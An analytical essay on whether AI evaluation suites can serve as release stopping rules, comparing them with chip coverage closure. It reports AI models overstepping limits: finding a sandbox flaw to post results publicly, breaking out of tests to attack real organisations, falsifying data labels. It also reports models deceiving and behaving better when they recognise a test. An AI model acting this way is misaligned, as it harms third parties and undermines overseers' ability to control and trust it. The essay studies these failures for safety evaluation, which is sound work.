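Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on expert judgement here. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion, partly because the new model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in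 Mythos 5.1.

The blogger thezvi, who reviews these documents, agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* with the same verdict on a later model, but complains that nobody can tell what higher number would have changed it. Having a number doesn't always help, though. For automated AI research, Anthropic looks for signs that AI has doubled its pace of development. METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model from the one under review, so it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong. But when the measurement is this uncertain, it's hard to tell whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed.

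Outside testers usually work to a deadline. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test Astra. For two of them it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but warned that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the time was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautioned that it had tested only a small range of undesirable behaviours. OpenAI published both warnings and released the model.

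OpenAI has since tightened its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In August, OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

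An outsider can learn from these statements what would count as dangerous and who reviews the evidence, but none of them gives a completeness criterion for deciding how much testing is enough.

The criteria can also change while a model is waiting for release. In May, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had a good reason, because its models had just attacked another company. Still, a developer that revises its rules shortly before a release may be tempted to fit them to the model. Intel tried to avoid this risk on the Pentium 4 by setting its tape-out criteria early.

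### When tests blocked a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them.

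OpenAI gave up a flagship product the day before its annual developer conference, which is good evidence that the tests affect its release decisions. But it isn't evidence that the tests were complete. One bad result is enough to hold back a model, just as one failing checker can hold back a chip at 40 percent coverage. If GPT-6.1 Astra also had a third problem that no test covered, the same two evaluations would still have blocked the model. Once OpenAI had fixed the two problems they detected, the model could have passed with the third still present.

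### Four conditions that chip teams rely on

Coverage closure works as well as it does because chip teams mostly have a written specification, a countable list of cases to test, a reliable checker, and a design that behaves in simulation as it will in use. The bugs in earlier sections show that each can fail on a chip, and AI developers have more trouble with all four.

AI developers do write specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that an October 2026 revision organised it around five values, including honesty and care. But reviewers can easily disagree about whether an answer shows care, while they would seldom disagree about whether a queue rejected its seventeenth word. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

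The list of behaviours keeps growing. For Astra, OpenAI increased the categories of misaligned behaviour it tracks from 6 to 11. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that it had noticed its agents communicating with other agents working for the same user, but that none of the card's tests measures how often this happens.

Other holes are found only through use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI told it to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The experiment's own instructions called for posting them on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI's evaluations had not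 captured this kind of persistence, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Even a behaviour on the list can't be treated as one bin. All the tests below ask whether Astra respects limits on what it may do:

| Situation | How often Astra broke the limit |
|---|---|
| A second model has just refused to allow a command | 0% |
| A warning or access error blocks the way | 19% |
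| A vulnerable service outside a hard hacking task offers a shortcut | 0% |
| A simulated hacking task leaves the internet open, and the rules don't mention it | 12% (60 of 499 runs) |
| The same task, with rules that more clearly forbid using the internet | 0.4% (2 of 500 runs) |

OpenAI ran the first three tests and AISI ran the other two. The third and fourth are quite similar. Both give the model a hard hacking task and a tempting target outside the task, yet the failure rates were 0 and 12 percent. A developer who filled the bin with only OpenAI's test would have recorded no failures.

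AI checkers are also less reliable. One of OpenAI's four laboratory tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63.33 percent, the equivalent of 38 correct answers, but it refused to answer many questions fully, and a model that refuses may still know the answer. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent, or 54 answers. Whether Astra crossed the threshold therefore depended on how OpenAI scored 16 questions that Astra did not properly answer. Counting them as correct was sensibly cautious, but a chip team would not accept a scoreboard that couldn't check about a quarter of the outputs.

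Sometimes the checker doesn't check for the behaviour that matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The score on a hacking test measures whether the model solved the problem, so it may not show whose computers the model attacked along the way.

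Anthropic later rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

The last condition, that the design should behave the same way in testing as in use, rarely worries chip teams, because RTL can't recognise a testbench and behave better in response. A language model may recognise a test and say so in its chain of thought, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI reports that Apollo saw it in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. For the older GPT-5.5, the figure at the second-highest setting was 27.7 percent.

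Awareness of being tested can make a model look better or worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking tasks might be simulated, sometimes because it had correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it knew were fake, the 12 percent would be much weaker evidence of real-world danger. AISI doesn't yet know how much this awareness affected the results.

### What a run without failures allows

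If a developer runs 30,000 independent tests that resemble real use and a perfect checker finds no failures, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that rate would still allow 100,000 failures.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
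| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the true numbers could be far lower. But the developer would have to run more than a billion tests to rule out more than one expected failure in a billion uses.

The limit also applies only to the kind of test the developer ran. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three puts the rate for the second prompt below 0.015 percent, but the rate for the first was 0.17 percent. A developer who had tried only the second prompt would have had a limit that was valid for that prompt but less than a tenth of the rate for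 the first.

Evaluation awareness weakens the limit further. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only n × (1 − r) of the n clean tests then provide any information about how it behaves at other times, so the limit becomes

3 / (n × (1 − r)).

If the model recognises a random half of the tests, the limit doubles, and the developer can offset this by running twice as many. But the model may recognise exactly the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, perhaps because they look the most contrived. Then running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

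### Forecasting failures that the tests never showed

A developer can learn more from a run with no failures by measuring how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by estimating the probability that each query produces a given harmful answer. A query that a model refuses once might still get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but for a broader class of answers they have to sample many answers to the same query.

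The riskiest queries follow a pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that a query must reach to be among the riskiest 1 in n, then for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. Here is an invented example in which the exponent halves each time n grows tenfold:

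| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

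Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

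This is probably the closest AI testing has come to a statistical stopping rule. A developer could keep testing and fixing the model until the forecast for the expected number of uses fell below an agreed limit. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold one. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but haven't shown it. They drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The developer also has to name a behaviour before forecasting it.

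### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Other safety-critical industries write a safety case instead of relying on a total. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases for advanced AI models and takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November 2026.

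Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar form. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic believes it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. In a safety case, a chip team would have to make the equivalent claim about its coverage model, and a critic could attack it directly. A team that reports only a coverage score can avoid making that claim.

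However, a safety case has no rule for deciding when the argument is complete. Anthropic's claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and two experts could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it justifies the claims. Several claims can also depend on the same assumption. For example, the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which would weaken every claim based on how the models behaved in tests.

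### Narrow uses and updates after release

An evaluation suite can come much closer to a stopping rule when the model has a limited job. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages into eight categories, and the software accepts only those eight answers. The model can't browse the web or run commands. The company draws 30,000 past messages at random, has people label them, and finds that the model never misfiles a safety complaint. If the company receives 10,000 messages a year, the limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about one such mistake a year. The clean run is strong evidence at this volume, though the same result would allow 100,000 failures in a billion uses. The tests are real messages, so the model has few cues that it is being tested, and the company can repeat them when a new product changes what customers write about.

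Developers of general models also have the advantage over chip teams that they can change the product after release. In the cost formula for chips, this means a late fix costs little more than an early one, so it makes sense to stop testing sooner. OpenAI used this approach with the model that escaped its sandbox. It had given only limited access and was watching the results, so it could pause the model, build new tests from the failures, and add a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor.

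Constantin estimates the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Monitoring can also catch problems only in the activity it covers. OpenAI's account of the long-running model, published on 20 July, reported no serious circumvention since access had resumed. The next day, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which its models had carried out from a separate test environment. Updating a model can't undo some harms. OpenAI can retrain a model that has broken into another company's computers, but the other company still has to deal with the break-in.

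### Would a stopping rule make sense?

The best argument for using an evaluation suite as a stopping rule is that coverage closure has never required a complete list of situations to test. Chip teams miss some and tape out with bugs, but they still benefit from deciding in advance what to test and explaining what they left out. An AI developer could likewise set out in advance which hazards to test for, what failure rates to accept and how many tests to run. Unexpected behaviour would still get through, as it does on chips, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept to its plan, which they can't do when the decision rests on expert judgement. By this argument, critics who reject any fixed suite because it can't anticipate every behaviour are holding AI models to a stricter standard than chips.

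The best argument against using coverage as a stopping rule for AI evaluations is that a model might behave differently whenever it recognises a test, which would put every result in the suite in doubt. A broken checker in chip verification casts doubt only on the results for the part of the chip it checks. If a model does recognise tests and change its behaviour, more tests or a longer coverage list would only add evidence that is doubtful for the same reason, and a published figure of 100 percent could do harm by persuading people that the question was settled.

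The argument in favour is clearly stronger for the company sorting messages. For a general model that can act on the internet, the argument against seems stronger at present, since Apollo declined to draw conclusions from its own low failure rates for this reason.

But developers can investigate how much evaluation awareness matters. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks, 53 percent fewer than the 73 for Sol. The simulation was fairly convincing. When another model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, while random guessing would give 50 percent.

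Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76 percent in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, the reduction was about 57 percent, so awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result. But OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model stated its suspicions.
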